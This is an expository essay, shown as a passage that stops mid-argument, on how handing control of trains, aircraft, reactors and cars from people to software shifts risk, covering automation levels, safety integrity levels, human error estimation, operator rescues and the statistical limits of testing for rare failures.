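# Human and Automated Control of Safety-Critical Systems, and Where the Risk Goes

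## Control, automation and the measurement of safety

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause major damage. Common examples are aircraft, railways, nuclear reactors, power grids and cars. People once controlled these systems by hand, moment to moment. Engineers have since passed much of that work to machines and then to software, and some developers now want to pass more of it to AI. Whether such a change makes accidents rarer depends on which parts of the work the software takes over. People can judge the effect only as well as they can count failures before and after the change.

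A train running at 120 km/h is approaching a stretch of line with a limit of 80 km/h. Someone or something has to know the train's speed and where the restriction begins, decide when and how hard to brake, and apply the brakes. As the train slows, the speedometer shows a lower speed, which informs the next braking decision. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. It consists of sensing, deciding, acting and feedback, which means that the effect of one action appears in the readings used to choose the next. The controller is the person, program or combination of the two that makes the decisions.

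Timing matters as much as judgement in this loop. Suppose the brakes slow the train by half a metre per second every second, an invented but plausible figure. Slowing from 120 to 80 km/h then takes about 620 metres, so the controller has to start braking well before the sign. If it starts five seconds late, the train travels about another 170 metres at full speed and enters the restriction too fast.

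Faults can enter at any point. On wet rails, the wheels may slide under braking and turn too slowly for the train's speed. A sensor that counts wheel turns then reads too low, and a simple program that relies on it will release the brakes too early, even though both the sensor and the program are working as designed. A driver might notice the trees going past too quickly, but might also be tired or have forgotten the speed restriction.

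### Degrees of automation

A handover is the transfer of a control function from people to software. It can be partial, covering only the braking, for example, or only the warning that comes before it. It also changes the human job. An operator controls the system directly, while a supervisor watches an automatic controller and has to step in when something goes wrong. This intervention is called a takeover. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) traces fifteen years of growth in supervisory jobs, whose holders have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

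Research on who should do what began in 1951 with a report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It contained a list of eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint in full. People, Fitts and his co-authors thought, surpassed the machines of the day at:

- detecting faint light or sound
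- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement

Machines surpassed people at:

- responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely
- repetitive, routine work
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- deductive reasoning, including computation
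- doing many things at once

Read literally, the list gives a rule: automate what the machine does better and leave the rest to the person.

Some entries are now out of date. Few people would still claim to be better than a computer at storing large amounts of information. Fitts and his colleagues expected such changes, and wrote that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". The more serious objection, which de Winter and Dodou report from the researchers Dekker and Woods, is that people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare, because giving a task to the computer also changes the person's abilities. A driver who no longer brakes for speed restrictions, for example, gets less practice at braking.

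De Winter and Dodou defend the list but claim less for it than its users usually do. They treat it as a theory of which functions engineers have in fact automated, namely those where machines outperform people on precision, power, speed or cost, and not as a guide to engineering decisions. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether automation improves safety, because a railway can become less safe overall even when a machine brakes better than a person. The 1951 report touched on this difficulty in remarks that anticipate what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later called the ironies of automation.

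*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles, is the source of a ten-level scale that replaced the either-or choice between human and machine control. In the version now in common use, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its program determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. For example, a cab display that recommends braking is at level 4, while a system that announces it is about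 to brake and gives the driver three seconds to cancel is at level 6.

A single scale of automation does not show which part of the job the computer is doing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. On one train, software may measure the speed and calculate the braking distance while the driver still chooses the moment to brake and moves the handle. On another, software may do all four, but only in an emergency. People might call either train "automated", so a safety analyst would learn very little from the word.

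These schemes describe a design better than they predict what people will do with it, and the level at which a train runs does not show how often it will crash. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by Kaber, agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the predictions often do not match what observers see in real ones.

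### Failure rates and safe states

For that, engineers need a failure rate, which is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour or per mile of operation. The rate excludes failures that hurt nobody, such as a speed controller stopping the train for no reason.

A stopped train is normally in a safe state, meaning that it can be left as it is without danger. Where such a state exists, designers can handle almost any detected fault by putting the system into it, which for a train means applying the brakes and sorting out the problem afterwards. An airliner at cruising height has no equivalent, so its controllers have to keep working even when they develop faults. Reactors fall in between, because operators can halt the chain reaction quickly but the fuel goes on giving off heat and needs cooling. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*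 (Feary and Roth, 2014) recounts how an earthquake and tsunami at Fukushima Dai-ichi in 2011 cut off all electrical power across several units, and with it the means of monitoring or controlling key cooling functions.

Some safety functions act only occasionally. For example, a driver may control the speed while a separate protection system brakes only when the driver goes too fast. The relevant measure for the protection system is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. Multiplying this probability by the frequency of demands gives the frequency of the accident. Using invented numbers, if drivers on a line go dangerously fast once in ten years and the protection fails once in every 1,000 demands, an unchecked overspeed should happen once in 10,000 years. This calculation is valid only if whatever led the driver to go too fast has not also disabled the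 protection.

Much of industry takes its safety targets from IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Engineers who follow it estimate the risk without a protective function, compare that risk with a tolerable level, and use the gap to assign the function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Function in demand at most once a year: probability of failure on demand | Function in demand more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
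|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, gives the per-demand limits as at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands at SIL 1 and at most one in 10,000 at SIL 4. The upper hourly limit for SIL 4, 10⁻⁸ per hour, equals one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous running. A fleet of 1,000 such units would have one roughly every eleven years.

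For hardware, these numbers are partly measurements, since engineers can calculate them from the known failure rates of components. For design faults, which include all software faults, the standard instead prescribes methods of development and checking that become stricter as the level rises. A team can follow the SIL 3 methods faithfully and still have no observed failure frequency for its program. It is therefore circular to call the program SIL 3 because the team used the SIL 3 process, and then read its failure rate off the table.

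Cook, Simpson and colleagues, from the naval side of BAE Systems, make a related complaint in *Three laws good*. The cost of verifying a complex system grows exponentially with the number of conditions it has to handle. Designers keep the cost down by excluding the awkward conditions and leaving them to the operator, which the paper calls residualization. The software then has an excellent safety figure for the conditions it covers, while the operator handles the rest, where analysts can support only very weak claims of success. The argument draws on engineering experience and case studies and includes no count of how often this happens, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

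The draft third edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), adds a clarification on artificial intelligence to the scope. It limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance. Voting is due to close on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027. The 2010 edition remains current until then.

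### Measured and unmeasured risk

A failure rate for one function is not yet the risk of the whole system. A railway can fail in many ways, and each of these is a failure mode with its own frequency, *f*, and its own average harm, *h*. The risk, *R*, is the sum over all of them:

R = f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ + f₃h₃ + …

If trains derail on a certain curve once in 50 years and each derailment kills 20 people (invented figures again), those derailments add an average of 0.4 deaths a year.

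The formula includes only the failure modes that analysts list. Feary and Roth report an objection by Sherry and colleagues that analysts add up the risks of individual components and so miss interactions between them. Strictly, a combination of faults is also a failure mode and belongs in the sum, but an analyst has to think of it first. Feary and Roth also cite a Boeing review of 75 fatal accidents in the worldwide commercial jet fleet between 2003 and 2012. In most of them, no major component had failed and the aircraft's systems were working as designed, so even perfectly accurate component failure rates would not have accounted for those accidents.

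It therefore helps to split the sum into measured and unmeasured risk. Measured risk is the expected harm from failure modes that people count well enough to estimate their frequency. Unmeasured risk is the expected harm from modes that nobody counts or foresaw, or that are too rare to estimate. Which category a mode belongs to depends on the records, so it can change without the mode becoming more or less dangerous.

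In a hypothetical example, a metro company replaces its drivers with software. All the figures are invented, and one unit stands for one expected serious injury a year.

| | Before the handover | After the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Measured risk | 10 | 4 |
| Unmeasured risk | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 11 | 13 |

The measured part of the risk covers speeding, missed signals and doors closing on passengers, which the company has logged for decades. The software does better on all three. From these records, the company honestly reports a 60 per cent fall in risk, but total risk, which includes what the company does not measure, has risen by 18 per cent.

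Of the nine unmeasured units, one might have been there before, two might come from small faults that drivers used to catch without anyone recording it, and six might come from a single error, present in every train, that will cause a collision on average once in 50 years and injure 300 people. After ten years of operation, there is about an 82 per cent chance that the collision has not happened. The record would then look superb even though the error remains, which is one reason why records and tests can prove less than people hope.

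The handover reduces measured risk by six units, so it lowers total risk as long as unmeasured risk rises by less than six. The company cannot calculate that rise because, by definition, it does not have the two values for unmeasured risk, 1 and 9.

The example shows only that a handover can move risk out of sight. Whether a particular handover does so has to be tested, and visible and hidden risk can also fall together. Feary and Roth judge that, overall, automation has raised reliability and improved safety, while adding failure modes that are hard to assess. They count driverless trains among the successes and attribute this to an environment that designers could describe, control and anticipate. Fences and platform doors prevent many situations that no analyst would have listed. Software that records every brake application also replaces guesses with counts, though this can make progress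 look like decline, because a company's reported risk rises when it starts logging a fault that was always there.

An analyst can test the hypothesis by listing the failure modes that a handover removes and those it adds, then finding out who, if anyone, is counting each. Feary and Roth want a larger share of the effort to go into searching for sources of risk, and less haste in screening out those that seem unimportant. In the case of the train approaching its speed restriction, analysts who considered only broken sensors might never list sliding wheels.

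## What operators get wrong and what they rescue

A railway that wants to replace its drivers needs to know how many accidents the drivers cause and how many they prevent. Engineers have estimated human error since the 1960s and have tables and formulas for it. They have very little for rescues, the actions that stop a developing fault from becoming an accident, because a successful rescue usually leaves no accident record.

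### Estimating human error

A human error probability is the number of times people get a task wrong divided by the number of times they attempt it. For a common task, such as reading a gauge, an analyst can count both. But reactor operators rarely face the emergencies that matter most, so analysts have to estimate the error probabilities for those emergencies by combining estimates for simpler tasks.

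The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst breaks a job into steps, such as reading a gauge, choosing a valve and closing it. The handbook's tables give a basic error probability for each step, which the analyst adjusts for stress, experience and the quality of the instructions. The analyst then works out which errors would make the job fail, and how often somebody would notice them in time.

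THERP also accounts for the way one person's error can make another's more likely. Suppose an operator and the colleague who checks the work each miss something once in 100 times. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss it once in 10,000 times. But the colleague may trust the operator and look less carefully. If the analyst judges this dependence to be high, THERP raises the checker's error probability from N to (1 + N)/2, which here is 0.505. The pair then fail about once in 200 times, so the check only halves the risk.

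HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker. Jeremy Williams, a British ergonomist, developed it in the 1980s. The analyst matches the whole task to one of a short list of generic types, each with its own basic error probability, and then picks from 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of its full effect applies:

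error probability = basic probability × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

For a routine, highly practised task, the basic probability of error is 0.02. A shortage of time to detect and correct mistakes can multiply this by up to 11. If the analyst judges that half of this effect applies, the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6, and the error probability is 0.02 × 6 = 0.12, or about one attempt in eight.

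The answer depends heavily on the judgement of "half". At one fifth it would be 0.06, and at the full effect it would be 0.22. Multiplying several conditions together can also give an impossible probability. For an operator who is fully short of time and also completely unfamiliar with the situation, which has a multiplier of 17, the result would be 3.74, so the analyst has to cap it at 1.

In 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested THERP, HEART and a third method, JHEDI, by asking 30 practising assessors to estimate 30 error probabilities already known from real data. About 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 38 per cent within a factor of three. For an error probability of 0.12, a factor of ten either way covers everything from about one error in 80 attempts to an error every time. The assessors did better at ranking, since the estimates of 23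 of the 30 correlated significantly with the true values. A later international study compared analysts' predictions with what crews did in a Norwegian reactor simulator, and found that even teams using the same method could reach quite different numbers. These methods therefore seem good enough for deciding which tasks in a plant to redesign first. They give much weaker support to a claim that a program would make fewer errors than a person, unless the difference is very large.

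Process-safety engineers, who work on chemical plants and refineries, often use a single round number instead. In layer of protection analysis, a common method for deciding whether a plant has enough safeguards, they usually assign an operator's response to an alarm a probability of failure on demand of about 0.1. They do this only if the alarm is clear and independent of whatever caused the problem, and the operator has a written procedure and enough time to follow it. The figure is more a cautious convention than a measurement, and it places the operator at the bottom edge of SIL 1.

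These methods count some rescues, such as an operator's response to an alarm, but only those that somebody planned for.

### The 94 per cent claim

The usual argument for automating driving is that human error causes about 94 per cent of crashes. The figure comes from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, summarised in *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015). From July 2005 to December 2007, investigators visited the scenes of 5,470 crashes involving light vehicles, a sample that NHTSA weighted to represent about 2.19 million crashes nationwide. They normally recorded one "critical reason" for each crash, meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. They assigned it to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 per cent and to the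 environment in 2 per cent, and could not identify it in the rest.

Visual Expert, a website on human factors, traces claims like the 94 per cent figure to a 1979 study in which driver error contributed to 92.6 per cent of accidents. But NHTSA says the critical reason is often the last failure in a chain of events, and warns that it "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) criticises people who quote the 94 per cent figure without that warning.

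In an invented example, a car with worn tyres slides off a badly drained bend while its driver is going slightly too fast. An investigator who can record only one reason will probably choose the driver's speed. New tyres or a better drain might have prevented the crash just as well, but neither the 94 per cent nor the 2 per cent would reflect that.

The survey was also poorly suited to finding vehicle faults. Its investigators relied on what they could see from outside rather than inspecting vehicles in detail, so they mostly recorded problems with tyres, brakes and the like. A Maine resident nevertheless disputed the value of vehicle safety inspections in testimony to state legislators, citing the figures as evidence that drivers cause 94 per cent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 per cent.

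Even if drivers were the sole cause of every crash in the 94 per cent, software would not necessarily prevent those crashes, because it would have to do the same work and could make some of the same mistakes. Of the crashes where the critical reason lay with a driver, investigators attributed 41 per cent to recognition errors, such as inattention or not looking properly, 33 per cent to decision errors, 11 per cent to performance errors, such as overcorrecting, and 7 per cent mostly to drivers falling asleep. A program doesn't fall asleep or look at a phone, but it can make decision errors such as misjudging a gap or wrongly assuming what another road user will do.

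Recognition errors and sleep together account for about 45 per cent of the crashes in the survey. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reclassified crashes from the same survey in 2020 and estimated that cars whose only advantages over human drivers were better perception and never becoming incapacitated would prevent about a third. To prevent most of the others, designers would also have to make the cars drive more cautiously than many people choose to. That is quite possible, and the crash rates of real driverless cars are better evidence of whether designers have done it.

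The survey also leaves out the crashes that drivers prevented, and reclassifying the recorded crashes cannot fill that gap. Investigators visited only crashes, so the survey includes drivers' failures but not the times a driver braked because a child was about to run into the road or swerved around somebody else's mistake.

### Rescues in the air

People draw the same conclusion about flying. Analysts attribute 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents at least partly to human error. In its 2016 plans for flying taxis, Uber named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and argued that operators would want to reach full autonomy "as quickly as possible".

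In 2013, a joint working group of the US aviation regulator (the FAA) and the airline industry looked at pilots more broadly. Besides accident and incident reports, the group used data from trained observers who sat in on 9,155 ordinary flights. Only about one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had planned it and entered it into the flight computer. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60 per cent of flights. The group concluded that pilots frequently reduce risk, and that "the aviation system is designed to rely on that mitigation".

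That reliance can be explicit. The group noted that some of the holding patterns stored in flight computers are wrong, and that the industry expects pilots to check them against other sources. Regulators may also approve less precise equipment on the assumption that a pilot will compensate, for example by confirming the aircraft's position on a map at the start of the take-off run. An airline that removed the pilot would have to replace these checks, and it would not find them in a list of pilot errors.

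In *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), NASA researcher Jon Holbrook estimates how often pilots manage malfunctions compared with how often human error contributes to accidents. From 2007 to 2016, jets worldwide made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80 per cent of those accidents, that makes about 310. An FAA and industry group estimated that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights, which would be about 48.8 million flights over the same period. That is more than 157,000 managed malfunctions for each accident involving human error.

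Pilots' unions cite this ratio. In *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), ALPA, the largest pilots' union in North America, says pilots intervene "to keep flights safe" more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. BALPA, its British counterpart, attributes the number to a NASA study. Holbrook himself calls it a "thought experiment", which is a better description. Many malfunctions are minor, and an aircraft's backups would cope with others if the crew did nothing, so managing a malfunction does not always prevent an accident. If only one in 157,000 managed malfunctions would otherwise have ended in an accident, pilots prevented about as many accidents in this way as human error helped to cause. If it was one in 1,000, they prevented about 48,800. Nobody knows the true fraction, so the ratio cannot show how much safety pilots add.

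However, BALPA fairly points out that malfunctions are only one of the things pilots deal with. The count leaves out weather, traffic and other people's mistakes.

In the full NASA study, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) tried to find rescues directly. They interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe something unexpected that had happened on a routine flight. They also interviewed 12 air traffic controllers, who averaged 33 years' experience. Nine of the controllers estimated that they made decisions outside the written procedures at least once a week, and seven of those nine said they did so at least once a day.

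The controllers had all filed safety reports, but none had used one to describe something that went well. They felt that adapting to problems was simply their job. The forms also do little to encourage such reports. NASA's incident reporting system has 14 categories for the type of anomaly and 17 for the main problem, but only four for what the controller did about it.

The researchers then looked for similar behaviour in flight recorder data. They trained a machine-learning program on 500 flights that were too fast when they descended through 1,000 feet and 500 that were not, so that it could recognise the conditions that come before excessive speed. Then they searched the uneventful flights for moments when the program's estimated probability of excessive speed was high and then fell. On one such flight the pilot selected a lower speed, and on another the pilot slowed the descent. Both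 aircraft reached 1,000 feet without setting off the airline's speed warning.

These look like small rescues, and the method is a promising way to find more of them. The evidence is still thin, because the researchers describe only two flights in detail and do not estimate how often such corrections happen. They also stress that the states the program picked out are not unsafe in themselves, and recorder data can't show why a pilot acted. The study establishes that operators make useful corrections that safety reports miss, but not how many accidents those corrections prevent or whether an autopilot would have made them too.

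### The missile warning of 1983

The most famous rescue of this kind took place in a Soviet bunker shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. A new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors the alarm was false. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

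The evidence does not establish that Petrov saved the world, though people often say he did. The story became public only in the 1990s and rests largely on the recollections of Petrov and his former commander, Yury Votintsev. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. For the false alarm to lead to a strike, his superiors would have had to pass on the warning, and the leadership would have had to order the strike before radar could confirm the missiles. Russian officials have since maintained that nobody would have launched on a warning from a single system, but it is hard to know how closely a frightened leadership would have kept to that in 1983.

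Petrov compared the warning with how a country would sensibly begin a nuclear war, which the satellite system had no information about. A designer could have programmed in that comparison, but only after thinking of it. If the missiles had been real, though, the same judgement would have been a disastrous failure to respond to an alarm. Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook up to date during the incident.

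### When removing operators makes a system safer

Rescues and errors belong in the same calculation. For a fixed amount of traffic, such as a year's journeys on one railway, let:

- *e* be the number of accidents that operators cause
- *m* be the number of faults that will lead to an accident unless someone or something steps in
- *s* be the share of those faults that operators rescue
- *a* be the number of accidents that the automation causes
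- *s′* be the share of the faults that the automation rescues

With operators, the railway has the accidents they cause plus the faults they fail to rescue, or *e* + *m*(1 − *s*). With automation it has *a* + *m*(1 − *s′*). Automation is safer only if its total is lower:

a + m(1 − s′) < e + m(1 − s)

Subtracting *m* from both sides and rearranging gives:

e − a > m(s − s′)

On the left is the reduction in accidents that controllers cause. On the right is the number of rescues that the railway loses.

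On an invented railway, *e* = 8, *m* = 100, *s* = 0.98 and *a* = 1. The drivers cause eight accidents a year and fail to rescue two of the 100 faults, which makes ten accidents in total. The software causes only one accident, but if it rescues 90 per cent of the faults, it misses ten and the total rises to 11. If it rescues 95 per cent, it misses five and the total is 6. The software breaks even with the drivers at 91 per cent.

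On this railway, drivers cause 80 per cent of the accidents. Removing them could still increase the number of accidents, although a manager who read only the accident reports might expect it to prevent nearly all of that 80 per cent.

The inequality depends on *m* and *s*, which accident records do not contain. The records do contain the number of faults that drivers failed to rescue, *m*(1 − *s*), which is two here. Many railways with different values of *m* and *s* would have that same number. The figures in the table are all invented, and they assume that drivers always cause eight accidents and that the software always causes one and rescues 90 per cent of faults.

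| Faults needing rescue (*m*) | Share drivers rescue (*s*) | Rescues a year (*m* × *s*) | Accidents with drivers | Accidents with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 98 | 10 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 998 | 10 | 101 |

The four railways have identical accident records, but the handover prevents most accidents on the first and multiplies them by ten on the last. More years of the same records would not distinguish the railways, because the records omit *m* × *s*, the number of faults that did not lead to accidents.

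Fault logs can put a rough upper limit on the number of accidents operators prevent, but only for the kinds of fault the logs cover. As with the 48.8 million flights, somebody still has to work out which faults would have become accidents if the operator had done nothing. Engineers can test that in a simulator by letting a fault run without intervention, though only for faults they have thought of. The corrections that Holbrook and colleagues looked for in flight recorder data could reveal others.

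The comparison is easy for some faults. If an operator responds correctly to a certain alarm nine times in ten, *s* for that fault is 0.9. An automatic shutdown that fails once in 100 demands has an *s′* of 0.99. The shutdown rescues the railway or plant more often than the operator did, so automation is safer even if it causes as many accidents of its own as the operator did. This is a strong case for automating responses to faults that engineers understand well. It doesn't extend to faults like Petrov's false warning, for which nobody has written a response or can estimate *s′*.

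Many companies try to avoid the choice by automating the work and having a person supervise. Then *s′* is the share of faults that the software and the supervisor together rescue. A supervisor who seldom drives the train may be less able to rescue a fault than the driver was.

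## What tests and operating records can prove

Before a handover, nobody knows how many accidents the new software will cause or what share of faults it will recover from. Developers run tests to find out, then count failures once the software is in service. Good software succeeds nearly every time, so they need to know how much a long run of successes proves.

### The rule of three

Suppose engineers test a train protection system by simulating *n* dangerous overspeeds, and it stops the train every time. If the system fails with probability *p* on each demand, independently of the other demands, the chance of this perfect result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even a bad system can get through a short test by luck. The engineers therefore look for the value of *p* at which so much luck becomes implausible. By convention, this is the value that would produce a perfect result only 5 per cent of the time:

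(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a procedure is carried out *n* times without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure probability is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for any *n* above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above 3 per cent at this level of confidence.

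The 95 per cent means that if the true failure probability were above 3/n, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. It is easy to misread as a 95 per cent chance that the true probability is below 3/n.

A target of 10⁻⁴ per demand, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, requires 30,000 tests without a failure. If each simulated overspeed takes a minute, the tests take three weeks. If the test plan allows for one failure, the number rises to about 47,400. British engineers also used simulated demands to test the protection software of the Sizewell B reactor.

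A controller that works continuously is much harder to test. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, the bottom of the SIL 4 range, a single unit would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a dangerous failure.

Both calculations assume that the system stays the same throughout, that the tests include each kind of situation about as often as real operation does, and that somebody notices every failure. If all 30,000 simulated overspeeds take place on dry rails, the engineers learn nothing about what happens when the wheels slide.

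### Testing for very rare failures

Software can be given a failure probability because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, even though a program in the same internal state always gives the same output for the same input. Weather, traffic and sensors supply these inputs, and some of them trigger a fault that has been in the program since it was written. If each input has a probability *p* of triggering a fault, and *K* inputs arrive every hour, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is about 1 − e^(−Kpt).

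In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA use this model to calculate how long a test of flight software would take. Their target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which gives an average of 10¹⁰ hours to the first failure (ten hours divided by 10⁻⁹). One copy of the system would take about 1.14 million years to run that long, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years. They add that such systems are usually too expensive for anyone to test more than ten copies.

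Even these figures understate the testing needed, because they are only the average wait for one failure, and a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate. Under the rule of three, the 10,000 copies would need to run for about 342 years without a failure.

In practice, developers usually fix the faults they find and test again, so failures become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends it to predict the failure rate of the latest version. If such predictions were trustworthy, developers could estimate a very low failure rate without testing long enough to observe rare failures.

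Butler and Finelli try this on data from an earlier experiment. One of the six programs failed on 98 per cent of inputs with one bug removed, and on 0.08 per cent with six removed. The logarithm of the failure probability falls roughly in a straight line as bugs are removed. To meet the target, a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second can fail on no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵ of them. According to the fitted line, the program reaches that level after 23 bugs are removed, and finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years. The other five programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The times are this long because meeting the target depends on removing the last bugs, and testers find bugs through failures, which the last ones rarely cause. The calculation also assumes that the line stays straight for another eleven orders of magnitude, which no data support.

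In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted several growth models to 51 months of takeovers by test drivers at Waymo, which develops driverless taxis. They concluded that the models could still help a company plan its testing, once corrected for their past forecasting errors. They warned against treating the trend in takeovers as a measure of safety. Takeovers may become rarer because the software has improved, or because test drivers trust it more and miss moments when they should step in.

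Testing is more practical for systems that receive very few inputs in ordinary use, because the length of a test depends on the number of inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate the average time to the first failure for systems that all meet the 10⁻⁹ target, assuming testers can try one input every tenth of a second.

| Inputs in normal operation | Expected test time on one copy |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
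| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

A reactor shutdown system, which may wait years for a demand, is closer to the bottom of this table than the top. But a tenth of a second per test is optimistic, because systems with few inputs usually take longer to process each one, and testers also have to check whether each answer was right. At one minute per test, the 16 days become 26 years. A target of 10⁻⁴ per demand is realistic for such systems, but a target of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours usually isn't.

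### Miles on the road

The rule of three also gives the best-known figure in the debate about driverless cars, 275 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculate that driverless cars would need to travel that far without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher than the American rate in 2013. That year, 32,719 people died on American roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo says its taxis had covered 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025.

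The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. If the cars' true death rate were the same as people's, Kalra and Paddock estimate that the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths along the way, to measure the rate to within 20 per cent. A lower rate would take even more miles to measure with the same precision. If the cars' true rate were 20 per cent lower than people's, the difference would become statistically significant after about 5 billion miles.

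Less serious harm is much easier to measure. Human driving leads to 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that the cars do no worse. A company can therefore have good evidence on injuries long before it has much on deaths. It cannot infer the death rate from the injury rate on its own, because the failures that kill people may differ from those that cause most injuries.

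### Evidence from outside the test

Besides test results, sensible engineers consider how carefully a program was written, how similar programs have performed and the mathematical checks on its design. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much this other evidence can contribute.

They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates (the prior) and updates them with the test results (the posterior). Suppose the assessor starts with no preference between failure rates, and the program then runs for *t* hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of getting through the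 next million. An assessor who expects it to last a million hours after such a short test must have believed nearly as much before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini then looked at where such a belief could come from. Good working methods tend to produce better programs, but nobody knows how much better at these extremes of reliability. Success with earlier programs is evidence only if the new one is similar, and those programs have seldom run for billions of hours either. Running several differently written versions helps less than it seems to, because the versions may fail together. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that all these kinds of evidence can raise confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to justify a claim like 10⁻⁹.

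### Conservative Bayesian inference

When a test produces few or no failures, the result of a Bayesian analysis depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor can hardly be expected to justify a probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

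Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work through an example with a driverless car. The assessor has to supply:

- an engineering goal, here a death rate 100 times lower than human drivers', or 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile
- the confidence, before any road test, that the car meets this goal, here 90 per cent
- a rate that no car could beat, here 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines will sometimes fail even if the software is perfect

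The claim to be tested is that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Infinitely many priors agree with the assessor's three statements. For a test without deaths, the most pessimistic of them puts all its weight on two failure rates. The 90 per cent goes exactly on the goal, the worst rate that still meets it. The other 10 per cent goes just above the human rate, where an unsafe car is hardest to detect because it is only slightly unsafe. (The limit of 10⁻¹⁵ makes no difference in this case.)

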